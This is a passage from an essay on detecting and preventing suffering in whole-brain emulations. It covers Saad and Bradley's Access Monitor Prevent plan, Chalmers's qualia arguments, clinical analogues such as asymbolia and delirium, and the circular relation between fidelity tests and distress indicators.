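This matters more for some tests than for others. Suppose 95 per cent of aware subjects and 20 per cent of unaware ones have a complexity score above the cutoff (the figures are invented). A high score would then raise the chance of awareness to 83 per cent for a patient who started at 50 per cent, but only to about 5 per cent for an early emulation that started at 1 per cent. Correct answers to questions about the volunteer's life are much less likely to occur by accident, so they would be strong evidence even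 in an emulation that had seemed unlikely to be aware, at least for a functionalist.

A monitor can't infer suffering from awareness and paralysis alone. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, and 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. People who are doing badly may be less likely to return a questionnaire, so the true proportion who are happy is probably lower. By contrast, about half of the surgical patients who responded were in pain.

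Hawkins, who treats unresponsive patients, argues that doctors should presume these patients are conscious and strongly consider painkillers for all of them, whatever the scans show. She thinks the patients may also suffer from fear or a loss of meaning, which painkillers would not relieve. The policy has a drawback, because some drugs make patients drowsy and may slow their recovery. The builders of an emulation have an easier choice because, unlike doctors, they can stop the program while they decide what to do.

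The command tests may also be worst at finding those who most need help. Imagining tennis for half a minute takes concentration, and a person in agony or panic may not manage it. Newborn babies would also fail, though few people now doubt that they feel pain. Builders who looked for pain only in emulations that had passed a command test would tend to miss the ones in the worst state.

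## A monitoring plan for a human emulation

In 2022 the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley proposed a plan for preventing suffering in software, which they call Access Monitor Prevent (AMP). They meant it for any advanced digital system that might be conscious, but concluded that whole-brain emulation suits it best. It has three parts:

- Access: builders create a system only if a normally functioning human could, in principle, turn into it through a series of small replacements that leave the brain working exactly as before.
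- Monitor: they track the system's functional states, meaning states defined by what causes them and what they cause in turn.
- Prevent: they keep the system out of every state that marks suffering in humans.

A normally functioning human is a conscious, rational adult without cognitive impairments, psychiatric disorders, drugs or brain implants. The replacements need only be possible under the laws of nature. The markers of suffering include reports, behaviour and any neural signs that brain science discovers. Builders can prevent suffering by sheltering the emulation from harmful events or by changing how it processes them. They can't follow Sandberg's suggestion to leave out its pain system, because no normal human works that way.

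### The dancing qualia argument

The access requirement is meant to ensure that a sign of suffering means the same in an emulation as in a person. The argument for this comes from the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the hurt of a burn. Chalmers imagines a silicon copy of his brain that works just as his does but sees blue where he sees red. He then imagines a series of part-silicon brains between the two, each with at most a tenth more silicon than the last. Somewhere in the series, two neighbours must see noticeably different colours.

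Chalmers then imagines surgeons installing in his own head the silicon circuit by which those neighbours differ, as a backup with a switch. Each flip would make the apple on his desk look blue instead of red, or red instead of blue. But the circuit does the same job as the neurons it replaces, so the rest of his brain would carry on as usual and he would notice nothing. Chalmers thinks it very implausible that a rational person who is paying attention could miss such a change, so he concludes that the copy sees red too.

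The same reasoning applies to pain. Suppose a comfortable person has a silicon copy whose pain is 8 on a scale of 10. If ten steps lead from one to the other, at least one step must change the pain by 0.8 points or more. Flipping the switch at that step would make the pain rise and fall while the person kept saying that nothing hurt.

Saad and Bradley's version starts from the premise that gradual, function-preserving replacements connect the emulation to a normal human. This is less obvious for software than for a brain made of chips, so Chalmers extends the series of replacements. He imagines tiny people taking over from the neurons, then fewer and fewer of them doing the work and keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does it all. A processor that updates the stored state of each neuron in turn works in much the same way. Speed is also a problem, because nobody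 could connect a circuit as slow as the Fudan simulation to a living brain. Chalmers replies that we can imagine slowing the brain down to match. The argument then leaves open only whether a change of speed could alter experience by itself, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to suppose that it could.

The argument also assumes that the emulation is functioning normally. The philosopher Ned Block has challenged what "normally" means in Chalmers's related "fading qualia" argument, in which a person's experience grows dimmer as chips replace their neurons, but the person still describes it as vivid. *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025) reports Block's reply that a person so wrong about their own experience is not functioning normally. Insisting that they are, because every part still does its job, assumes what the argument is supposed to prove. The same objection applies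 to someone who misses a change from red to blue. Mogensen expects that someone will find a way to repair the argument.

Another premise is that a normal person should notice the effects of switching between very different experiences. This doesn't cover small differences. If the emulation's pain differed from the human's by only one point, the change could be made in ten steps of 0.1, each of which might go unnoticed. Saad and Bradley accept this and conclude only that the emulation and the human have similar experiences. Chalmers also admits that experiences outside a person's attention might change unnoticed, though he finds it odd that only those should depend on what the brain is made of. The argument therefore might not apply to an emulation's constant dull ache.

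Finally, the argument requires that no normally functioning mind could miss such a change. Integrated information theory implies that one could, because moving a mind onto an ordinary computer would remove nearly all its consciousness without changing what it says. Saad and Bradley count this against the theory, but a supporter of the theory would instead doubt the premise. According to Mogensen, Chalmers himself now considers the fading qualia argument the stronger of the two.

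Mogensen replies to the fading argument that, as chips replace neurons, it becomes indeterminate whether the system still has brain activity, and so whether it is conscious. If he is right, a finished emulation might feel nothing. Monitoring it would then waste effort, but no one would suffer. It would be much worse if an emulation suffered while functioning exactly like a comfortable person. Chalmers's argument is a fairly good reason to think this unlikely, though he does not claim to have proved it.

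### Applying the plan to an unfinished emulation

No series of function-preserving replacements connects a malfunctioning emulation to a healthy adult. Chalmers restricts his claim to rational systems whose mechanisms are unimpaired. He sets aside people who are blind but believe they can see, because "anything goes" when a system's ways of forming beliefs are impaired. So during debugging, when an emulation most needs monitoring, his argument gives builders no reason to believe that an emulation that seems calm is comfortable.

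Strictly applied, AMP would forbid unfinished emulations altogether. That would solve the problem if builders could get an emulation right the first time, but they find its faults by running it. Similarly, Saad and Bradley recognise that builders can't check the access requirement by constructing the series of part-silicon brains, because that would mean creating systems the plan has not yet permitted. Builders would have to check it in theory, for example by using laboratory experiments to show that each artificial neuron does what a living one does. This would catch bad models of neurons, but not missing synapses or an inhibitory neuron that the software had labelled as excitatory.

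Saad and Bradley also consider extending the plan to emulations of people who do not function normally, provided that researchers can tell what those people experience. An emulation whose only fault resembled a well-studied stroke might then qualify. Most faults will have no such match. For example, no patient has a brain that lacks every neuromodulator. Saad and Bradley leave non-human animals to future work, so the plan also excludes the emulated flies and mice that will probably come before any emulated human.

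A stricter variant, which Saad and Bradley prefer morally but mention only in a note, suits unfinished emulations better. Builders would let the system enter only states that clearly mark the absence of suffering. If an emulation entered a pattern of activity nobody has seen in a human, this variant would stop it, whereas the main version of the plan would let it keep running because the pattern matches no known marker of suffering. The stricter rule is safer, but early on almost every state would be unfamiliar, so the builders could hardly run the emulation long enough to repair it.

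### Whether suffering always has a marker

AMP relies on the assumption that humans suffer only when functional markers of suffering are present. This is hard to dispute if the markers include everything brain science will ever discover, because suffering presumably makes some difference to how a brain works. But builders can use only the markers they know. Saad and Bradley accept that people can suffer without showing it in their behaviour, so the plan depends heavily on knowing the neural signs.

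The patient who felt pain without most of the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala shows how incomplete that knowledge is. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes this patient, Roger, who lost these regions almost completely to a viral infection at 28. Researchers put one of his hands behind a curtain in water at either 0°C or 33°C, without telling him the temperature. In the warm water, he rated his pain at or near zero and kept his hand in until they ended the trial. In the cold water, he reached the top of the pain scale in three of four trials and pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for a group of healthy men, most of them younger.

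Roger's case does not refute the assumption, because his pain showed clearly in his behaviour. But if an emulation with the same damage could neither move nor speak, its builders would have only neural signs, and the Neurologic Pain Signature might well miss its pain.

### Emma

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe an emulation that AMP, which they had proposed three years earlier, could not protect. In their scenario, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind has emulated flies, mice and monkeys and now attempts a human. It builds the emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of volunteers and sets many of her parameters to the average across their brains.

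Averaging several working brains may produce one that doesn't work. If one brain relies on a strong connection in one place and a weak connection in another, and a second brain has the reverse, their average has two middling connections that may do neither job. Emma's processing is at first so incoherent that she can hardly be said to believe or want anything, and it is unclear whether she is conscious. After the equivalent of several million years of trial and error, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic, probably with real sensations and emotions. She needs the equivalent of about another million years to think coherently.

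Bradley and Saad give two reasons to doubt that OpenMind could monitor Emma and keep her out of states that correspond to suffering in humans, as AMP recommends. First, for much of her training her states lie well outside the normal human range, possibly beyond anything neuroscience understands by then. She might even suffer what they call alien harms, which no human can undergo or imagine. Second, OpenMind has little incentive to prevent Emma's suffering as such, but a strong incentive to prevent "the appearance that Emma is suffering".

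The difficulty with unfamiliar states comes partly from how OpenMind builds her. An emulation based on one person's scan would start much closer to a human brain, and some of its faults would resemble known injuries. This is a reason to copy individuals instead of averaging them. Copying an individual would not help with runaway activity or missing neuromodulators, which can push a copy of a single brain just as far from anything a neurologist has seen.

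The company's incentives would remain a problem however it built Emma, even if nobody deliberately concealed her distress. When OpenMind's staff dislike a pattern in her thought or behaviour, software adjusts her parameters until the pattern disappears. If they treated a distress alarm as one more error to remove, the software might repair the cause of the distress, but it might also silence the alarm by weakening the signal to the monitored cells or training her to stop complaining. Builders can reduce this risk by keeping at least some distress indicators out of the fitting process and letting someone with no stake in the project check them.

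Emma's speed is a further obstacle. In one later stage of testing, about ten million years pass for her in just under two years of ordinary time. If a single copy lived through all of it, a staff member who took one minute to respond to an alarm would leave her in distress for about ten years. At that speed, only an automatic monitor could act in time. Alternatively, the builders could run her more slowly until they trusted her.

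Bradley and Saad present the story as a thought experiment, not a forecast, but it shows that they doubt whether monitoring under their own plan would work during development.

### What an emulation says about its own pain

A human emulation with working language could tell its builders how it feels. According to *Properties of Pain Assessment Tools for Use in People Living With Stroke*, self-report scales and questionnaires are the most common way to assess pain in clinical practice. But brain damage can make people's reports of their own condition inaccurate, and the faults in an unfinished emulation may have the same effect on its reports.

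People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but do not seem to mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases since 1928. The first patient could tell sharp from dull, yet hardly reacted when doctors pricked or struck her. *Pain suffering and the self* describes a later group of six patients. None of them withdrew from painful stimuli or reacted to threatening gestures as most people would, and they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves.

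An emulation with a similar fault might truthfully say that the virtual stove was burning its hand, but leave the hand there. A monitor that treated every report of pain as distress would raise a false alarm. It would be better to ask for separate ratings of the pain's intensity and its unpleasantness, as researchers did with Roger. They explained the difference by comparing intensity to how loud a radio is and unpleasantness to how much it bothers the listener. An emulation with asymbolia should rate the intensity high and the unpleasantness low.

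Saad and Bradley suggest giving digital minds an artificial form of asymbolia to spare them suffering. It is hard to know what to change. Researchers have linked the condition to damage around the insula, but the strokes in the group of six also affected neighbouring areas, and Roger, who had lost nearly all of his insula on both sides, suffered more than most people. An emulation that ignored threats as the stroke patients did would also need protection from its surroundings.

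Patients with anosognosia are unaware of a disability. *The neurological implications of metacognition* gives a rate of 10 to 18 per cent among people who have just had a stroke that weakened one side of the body. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* describes paralysed patients who say they can climb stairs, or insist they have just moved when they have not. An emulation with this fault might say it had waved when its virtual arm had not moved. It might also say it was comfortable when it was not, but the clinical evidence is about denial of paralysis and only indirectly supports the possibility of denial of pain.

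Some of these patients seem to know about the paralysis they deny. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* says they may avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment in which words about paralysis, but not neutral words, made such patients slower than healthy people to respond to a target. A monitor could try the same test with words about pain. If an emulation says it is comfortable but the words slow it down more than they slow a copy without the suspected injury, something in it is probably registering the injury, though the test cannot show whether it suffers.

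Delirium, a temporary state of severe confusion, is perhaps the closest human equivalent to Emma's dreamlike stage. *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care* (Tietgen, Behnen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 77 hospital patients, aged 82 on average, after they recovered. About two-thirds recalled fear or anxiety, nearly 60 per cent recalled seeing things that were not there, and a third remembered some moments as bizarre or even funny. One believed the hospital was a fake and its staff were murderers. *Validation of the 4AT for assessing recovery from delirium* assessed patients while they were still ill and found distress in 64 per cent at the first assessment, moderate to severe in a quarter.

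An incoherent emulation may therefore be frightened even though its thoughts make no sense. If it says murderers are holding it prisoner, the builders can be sure the story is false, but they should take the fear seriously. They should also ask about its feelings while it is incoherent, since it may later remember the episode as shorter than it was. Among Tietgen and colleagues' patients, 44 per cent remembered the delirium as shorter than their records showed, and only 4 per cent remembered it as longer.

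Quiet confusion is easier to miss. *Delirium Superimposed on Dementia in Perioperative Period and Intensive Care* reports that doctors often fail to diagnose hypoactive delirium, which makes patients sleepy and lethargic. Only six of the 77 patients had this form, so the interviews are weak evidence of how frightening it is. Patients said that things like conversation and reminders of the date and where they were had helped. Builders could easily give an emulation the same reminders. The three patients whom staff had physically restrained remembered intense fear and anger, which is another reason to get an emulation's movements working before its senses.

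A stroke can also take away language while leaving a person conscious and able to feel pain. Schuster, Hoyer and colleagues (2020), in *Use of analgesics in acute stroke patients with inability to self-report pain*, reviewed the records of 909 stroke patients. Staff had recorded pain in 42 per cent of those who could not communicate and 47 per cent of those who could, a difference that could be due to chance. But among patients given painkillers for pain, staff recorded the drugs' effect for 49 per cent of those who could communicate and for only 2 of 22 who could not. Despite the similar rates of recorded pain, staff may have missed more of it in patients who could not speak, because they had to rely on signs such as moaning, restlessness and facial expression. *Physicians' and nurses' experience of using the Abbey Pain Scale*, a study of cancer care, found that staff often thought a score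 based on such signs was too low and usually gave pain relief anyway.

An emulation with damaged language might be silent, produce fluent nonsense or answer "yes" to everything. Its builders can ask "Are you in pain?", restore the saved state it started from, and then ask "Are you free of pain?" If it says "yes" to both, neither answer is evidence of whether it is in pain. They should also mix in questions whose answers they know, such as what the volunteer's name is, to find out whether it understands questions.

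### What the plan offers a finished emulation

AMP is much more useful once extensive testing has shown that an emulation of a healthy adult volunteer works as the volunteer did. The emulation's reports about its pain would then deserve roughly as much trust as the volunteer's did. If certain brain activity had reliably indicated pain in the volunteer, the same activity should be a good indicator in the emulation, and its absence would be some reassurance. The builders would also know what to avoid without settling on a theory of consciousness, because whatever would make the volunteer miserable, such as grief, isolation or endless work, would probably make the emulation miserable too.

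The plan would also limit how builders could improve a working emulation. Saad and Bradley suggest allowing small changes, such as 1 per cent more memory, and using each approved version as the starting point for the next. Seventy such rounds would double the emulation's memory. Saad and Bradley acknowledge that each round weakens the evidence about what the system feels. To limit this, builders could compare every version with the original volunteer as well as with the previous version.

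Monitoring would have to continue after the emulation left the laboratory, because even if every copy starts in a well-tested state, its owner may then treat it badly. OpenMind sells Emma to armies and totalitarian governments, and Bradley and Saad doubt that licensing agreements could protect her everywhere.

It may be impossible to keep a useful emulation out of every unpleasant state, since even a good human life contains some suffering. Saad and Bradley consider relaxing the plan to permit limited suffering if the emulation's life is worth living and the suffering also benefits the emulation. Emma's consent would be worth little, because her makers shaped her values and deceived her about her situation. A faithful copy of a volunteer who had agreed to the risks before the scan would be better placed to say whether it still agreed.

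## Testing fidelity and distress indicators at once

Saad and Bradley's plan is useful only after tests show that an emulation works as its original did. The tests proposed so far cover thinking and movement much better than feeling. The obvious way to test an emulation's emotional circuits is to do something unpleasant to it and see whether it reacts normally, but a monitor would use those same reactions to detect distress.

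### A test battery without pain or mood

The most detailed proposal is Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025). Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which criticised Eon's fly. They would give the volunteer and the emulation the same battery of tests and compare their score profiles.

Some of the tests compare the network's activity by how often neurons fire, how much the gaps between spikes vary, how strongly the firing of different cells is correlated, and how complex the response to a stimulus is. Others are standard psychological tests, such as the N-back task, in which a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter a set number of places earlier. Further tests cover navigation, dexterity, language, planning, social understanding and personal memories.

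None of the tests Linssen and Koene name measures pain or mood. The closest are one questionnaire about self-control and planning, and two about mystical or spiritual experience. The list is only illustrative, but the omission is surprising because they expect that cheap emulations might have mental disorders, including some "not found in nature". They also discuss an emulation that suffers and asks its operator to end the simulation. A pain scale and a depression questionnaire would be easy to add.

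The gap matters because an emulation could do well on every other test and still have abnormal feelings. People born unable to feel pain would presumably do as well as anyone on the N-back task. In Corder's study, mice with silenced pain cells still pulled their paws away from a pinprick and learned to prefer sugar. Linssen and Koene themselves call even a comprehensive battery "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for fidelity.

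High fidelity is also different from well-being. Linssen and Koene point out that the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too, so its test scores should match the person's, not improve on them. By the same reasoning, an accurate copy of a depressed volunteer would be depressed. Its low mood would be a sign of good copying but still bad for the emulation. Conversely, a cheerful volunteer might become miserable on waking up as software, even if the copy had no faults. Linssen and Koene expect people's needs and goals to change after uploading, so they suggest testing the emulation straight away, before these changes confuse the comparison.

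### Averages and synthetic brains

Zanichelli and colleagues describe emulations on scales for eleven features, from the accuracy of the wiring to how long learning lasts. None of the features is about emotion, although one covers personality. The researchers recommend a suite of tests covering predictions of neural activity, behaviour in a virtual body and responses to controlled disturbances.

ZAPBench, one of the most advanced existing tests, uses recordings from larval zebrafish. A model receives ten seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons and has to predict the next 30 seconds. Its score is based on the average error per neuron, which could hide a serious fault in a small circuit. If the error is 10 units in the 1 per cent of cells that matter most for pain and 1 unit in the rest, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, only 9 per cent worse than if the error were 1 unit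 in every cell. Builders should therefore score emotional circuits separately.

Under another proposal, the "embodied Turing test", a virtual animal would pass if it explored, learned and responded to threats just as a real one does, regardless of its internal workings. The test does at least include a reaction to danger, but a body model can hide faults in the emulated brain, as it does in Eon's fly.

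Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* addresses a different obstacle, the lack of a fully understood brain to check a reconstruction against. According to Carboncopies (2025), there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons. The foundation therefore uses software to grow virtual brain tissue and generate the microscope images that a scan of it would produce. Researchers try to rebuild the circuit from these images. Because the organisers know every connection and what the circuit does, they can score each reconstruction on its structure, activity and behaviour. The first circuits are simple, and later ones are more realistic.

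The organisers could hide a simplified pain pathway in the tissue and see whether a reconstruction method recovers it. This test would be harmless and could show, for example, that a method tends to lose inhibitory synapses. But the organisers know only the circuit's wiring and function, not whether it feels anything, so a synthetic brain cannot show how often an indicator misses distress.

### The circularity problem

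The difficulty with testing emotional circuits can be set out as three premises:

1. A monitor can trust a distress indicator only if the emulation is faithful in the circuits that produce it.
2. Builders judge whether the emotional circuits are faithful by whether the emulation responds normally to harmful stimuli.
3. Those responses are the distress indicators.

It follows that the builders must rely on the indicators to establish the fidelity that would justify relying on them.

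The argument is weaker when the builders have good records of the original animal. Suppose a living mouse grimaced when its ankle was inflamed, and its emulation does the same even though nobody adjusted it to do so. The emulation could have failed this test, so passing it is evidence of fidelity.

The circularity of testing fidelity and distress indicators against each other causes more trouble when the emulation fails. If it doesn't grimace when the original would have, the builders know that something is wrong, but not whether the fault has removed the pain or only the grimace. If the emulation enters a state that the original never did, they have no records of the original in that state to compare it with. Both situations will be common during development.

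### How much a quiet reading shows

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an emulation is in distress during a run. In a faithful emulation, the indicator has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, so it stays quiet in 20 per cent of distressed runs and 90 per cent of the others. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of distress after a quiet reading is

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 2.4%

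Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the emulation is broken, and that a broken one gives a quiet reading 70 per cent of the time whatever it feels. The chance of a quiet reading is then

- with distress: 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45
- without distress: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80

and the chance of distress after a quiet reading is

(0.10 × 0.45) / (0.10 × 0.45 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.045 / 0.765 ≈ 5.9%

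If the emulation is certainly broken, a quiet reading is equally likely with or without distress, so the chance stays at 10 per cent. Alarms also become less informative:

| Chance that the emulation is broken | Chance of distress after a quiet reading | Chance of distress after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 47% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 41% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 23% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

These figures assume that a fault does not change the chance of distress, which is doubtful. Too little inhibition might cause pain, and a missing pain pathway might prevent it. If a broken emulation had a 30 per cent chance of being in distress, the overall chance before any reading would be 20 per cent. A reading that showed no distress would lower it only to 15 per cent, which is still higher than the 10 per cent for a faithful emulation that nobody had checked.

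Evidence of fidelity is therefore useful even if it isn't proof. Reducing the chance of a fault from 50 to 10 per cent roughly halves the risk that remains after a reading that shows no distress. Whether a remaining risk of 3 per cent is low enough to continue depends on the builders' stopping rules.

### Gravitational waves and thermometers

Other sciences have had similar problems. The sociologist Harry Collins called one of them the experimenter's regress. As Perovic (2017) summarises it in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, scientists consider an instrument good because it produces good results, and consider the results good because a good instrument produced them. Collins thought only agreement reached on other grounds could end the regress.

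Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who claimed around 1970 to have detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To find out whose detectors worked, physicists gave the bars small electrostatic pulses of known strength and checked whether the detectors registered them. Collins argues on his page at Cardiff University that Weber could have defended his claim for longer by rejecting this calibration. A detector that responds to an electrostatic pulse might not respond to a gravitational wave, or vice versa.

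The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration is a reasonable way to check an instrument independently of the result in dispute. Weber's case partly supports Franklin. According to Nautilus, critics also questioned Weber's use of recordings made four hours apart, and by 1975 physicists agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated. If a method finds simultaneous signals in recordings from different times, something is wrong with it, whatever gravitational waves are like. A monitor can use the same kind of check. For example, if an indicator raises an alarm when the emotional circuits are switched off, its alarms cannot depend on those circuits.

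Builders can inject artificial signals into an emulation, which correspond to electrostatic pulses. They can use these signals to stimulate the facial motor nucleus and check that the face moves, which tests the last step in producing the behaviour without involving pain. But to test the link between the pain cells and behaviour, they would have to activate those cells, which might cause pain.

Thermometers are a more encouraging case. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how scientists could know that a thermometer was right before they had a correct one to compare it with. Reading temperature from a liquid's height requires knowing how the liquid expands with temperature, which they could learn only by measuring temperature. Lecture notes from NYU reproduce the book's figures for three thermometers, each marked 0 at water's freezing point and 100 at its boiling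 point. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol one read 44 and the water one read 26.

In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type but different construction. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well. That agreement was a reason to prefer air, although it did not prove that air expands evenly. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes Chang's view that there was no final proof, and that scientists made progress by using imperfect standards to build better ones, a process he calls epistemic iteration.

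A monitor could start in the same way, with human reports of pain, and improve its indicators from there. Unlike in thermometry, though, one fault in an emulation can change both the distress and the indicator's reading. Regnault could put two thermometers in the same bath, and a badly made one did not change the temperature of the water.

Philosophers also disagree about whether scientists can calibrate any test of consciousness. Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, answers two sceptical arguments and concludes that nothing is wrong with such calibration. Mckilliam, in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, thinks that epistemic iteration faces serious challenges in this field, partly because our access to consciousness is so limited. But builders have a narrower task, because to escape the circle they need to show that the emulation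 works as the original did, not explain why the original could feel.

### Checking one circuit at a time

Premise 2 is the easiest to challenge, because builders can check emotional circuits without hurting the whole emulation. For example, they can compare a model synapse with a living one measured by dual patch-clamp recording. Researchers attach fine glass electrodes to two neurons, stimulate one and measure the effect on the other. Zanichelli and colleagues consider these recordings the best data on how neurons affect each other, but too laborious for mapping large circuits.

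Builders can also run a circuit alone, feed it inputs recorded in the living animal, and compare its output with the animal's recorded output. A few thousand amygdala cells with no cortex or body are less likely to suffer than a whole brain, though nobody can rule out that they would.

Testing parts separately can miss faults that appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a small error in inhibition may be harmless in each circuit but cause runaway activity once the builders connect the circuits. Checking parts can find many faults before the first full run, but the builders still have to test the complete emulation.

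Some checks take very little effort and require no harmful stimulus. Linssen and Koene suggest running the same model with different timesteps or levels of numerical precision, since long timesteps can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. If a twitch disappears when the builders halve the timestep, it was probably a numerical error.

### Disturbances held back from fitting

Recordings of undisturbed activity leave many possibilities open. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, explain why a model can match such recordings perfectly and still respond wrongly when something disturbs it. They work with a system that has two stable states. Without the random noise, and with simple numbers for its constants, it follows

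dx/dt = x − x³ + b × u

Here x is the state of the system, u is the strength of an outside push and b is how sensitive the system is to pushes. When u is 0, b has no effect, so no amount of recording from the undisturbed system can reveal it.

Suppose that x = −1 is a calm state and x = 1 an alarmed one, and that b is 1 in the original and 0.5 in the emulation. With no push, both stay calm. A lasting push u alarms the system only if b × u exceeds about 0.385, so a push of 0.5 alarms the original (1 × 0.5 = 0.5) but not the emulation (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). If b were instead too large in the emulation, some pushes that barely affect the original would alarm the emulation.

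A weaker push can expose the fault without alarming either the original or the emulation. With u = 0.2, the original settles at about −0.88 and the emulation at about −0.95, a difference the builders can easily measure because they can inspect every variable. They could record how a living animal responds to warmth, unfamiliar sounds and gentle stimulation of single neurons, fit the emulation to some of these responses, and test it on the rest.

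García Alanis and colleagues used simulated systems to test the value of disturbances. They trained two identical neural networks on 60 of these systems, one on undisturbed behaviour and the other on responses to pushes. When both networks were given only two to five measurements from each of 20 new systems, the one trained on pushes better predicted how those systems would respond. This was mainly because its training data included the effects of pushes, and less because the pushes produced more states to learn from.

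The systems had only one variable, which the researchers could observe without error, so the experiment shows that the principle works but not how well it would work in a brain. The network also worked for a push slightly stronger than any in its training, but the researchers do not claim that it would work for much stronger ones. This is a serious limit for studying distress, because some mechanisms, such as the release of the brain's own opioids, may hardly operate until pain is strong. An emulation could therefore respond correctly to every mild disturbance and still lack these mechanisms.

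### Comparison with known lesions

Emulations can also be tested against animals with known brain damage. Builders could disable the front of the insula in one copy of an emulated mouse and see whether its grimace weakens while its writhing continues, as happened in the McGill experiments. A model that produced a grimace for the wrong reasons would be unlikely to reproduce this pattern. However, the McGill result comes from only four mice, so a mismatch might mean the finding was wrong.

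Zanichelli and colleagues argue that experiments that destroy cells are less useful for building models, because their effects on a circuit are imprecise and often irreversible. A living brain also adapts in the weeks after an injury, which an emulation with fixed synapses cannot do. Temporarily silencing cells, as in Corder's experiment, allows a fairer comparison. With either method, the builders would have to apply a painful stimulus to at least one copy of the emulation.

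Existing lesion studies can also weaken premise 1 without causing new pain. An indicator can be informative in a broken emulation if the builders know how the emulation is broken. Suppose they find that an emulated mouse has lost the front of its insula. They should then compare its grimace with those of real mice with that damage, in which a weak grimace is compatible with pain. This works only for faults that resemble an injury somebody has studied.

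### Agreement between indicators

Animal welfare researchers cannot observe feelings directly either. Browning (2023), in *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, calls welfare a "hidden" target and proposes a way to test indicators of it. She distinguishes causes of good or bad welfare, such as food or company, from effects, such as calls or stress hormones. Researchers start with a plausible assumption, such as that better food improves welfare, then vary the food and check whether the proposed indicator changes as expected. They repeat the test with a different assumption, such as that company improves welfare. If the indicator changes as expected each time, they can use it to test other indicators.

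The repetition matters because one assumption might be wrong, but several unrelated errors are unlikely to give the same result. Chang describes something similar in the history of measuring very high temperatures. According to the NYU notes, the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured them by how much pieces of clay shrank, and his critics' methods were as poorly established as his own but had the advantage of agreeing with each other.

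Agreement is weaker evidence in an emulation, where one fault can affect every indicator. Take the earlier example, with a 50 per cent chance that the emulation is broken, and suppose that a broken emulation silences all its indicators together 70 per cent of the time. In a working emulation, each indicator makes its errors independently. The results are:

| Number of indicators, all quiet | Chance of distress |
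|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 6.9% |

A second quiet indicator helps a little, but ten quiet indicators are less reassuring than one. Ten indicators with a specificity of 90 per cent would usually produce at least one false alarm in a working emulation, so the absence of any alarm suggests a fault. If two indicators each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, two quiet readings would lower the chance of distress to 3.4 per cent.

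A monitor should choose indicators that fail for different reasons. The grimace depends on the face, place preference depends on learning, and the lasting activity that Kauvar and colleagues recorded depends on slow signals between neurons. But all three also depend on the path that carries the injury signal into the brain. If the builders simulate an injury and none of the three indicators changes, the monitor should check that path first.

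### Indicators used to tune the emulation

An indicator stops being independent evidence once builders use it to tune the emulation. Suppose 90 per cent of faithful emulations and 20 per cent of faulty ones would react to a pinprick as the original did. If the chance that an emulation is faithful starts at 50 per cent, a correct reaction raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 82 per cent. But if software adjusts the parameters until the reaction is correct, nearly every emulation will pass, faithful or not. The chance then stays at about 50 per cent, unless the fitting provides other evidence.

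Choosing between versions has the same effect even if nobody adjusts a parameter. If each of ten faulty versions has a 20 per cent chance of reacting correctly by luck, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Builders who keep only that version may mistake it for a good emulation. They should record how many versions they tried and test the chosen one on something new.

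Linssen and Koene want test scores to measure how closely an emulation matches its original, but they also suggest optimising models for the highest fidelity within a budget. The same scores cannot fully serve both purposes, and Linssen and Koene do not resolve this problem. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly describe fitting a model to recordings and then testing it against the same recordings, although elsewhere they recommend testing on activity that the builders have held back.

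A model tuned on one response can still be tested on others. Shiu and colleagues tuned their fly model on MN9's response to sugar, so reproducing that response was not new evidence for the model, but its other predictions could still have failed. Tuning is a bigger problem in a model with millions of adjustable numbers, which can fit one response in many ways without getting the rest right.

Tuning can also suppress an indicator without relieving the distress, as it might with Emma. If outsiders check some indicators that the builders kept out of the fitting, the outsiders should report only whether the emulation passed. Even pass-or-fail results leak information if the builders keep submitting new versions until one passes.

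### Validation that causes distress

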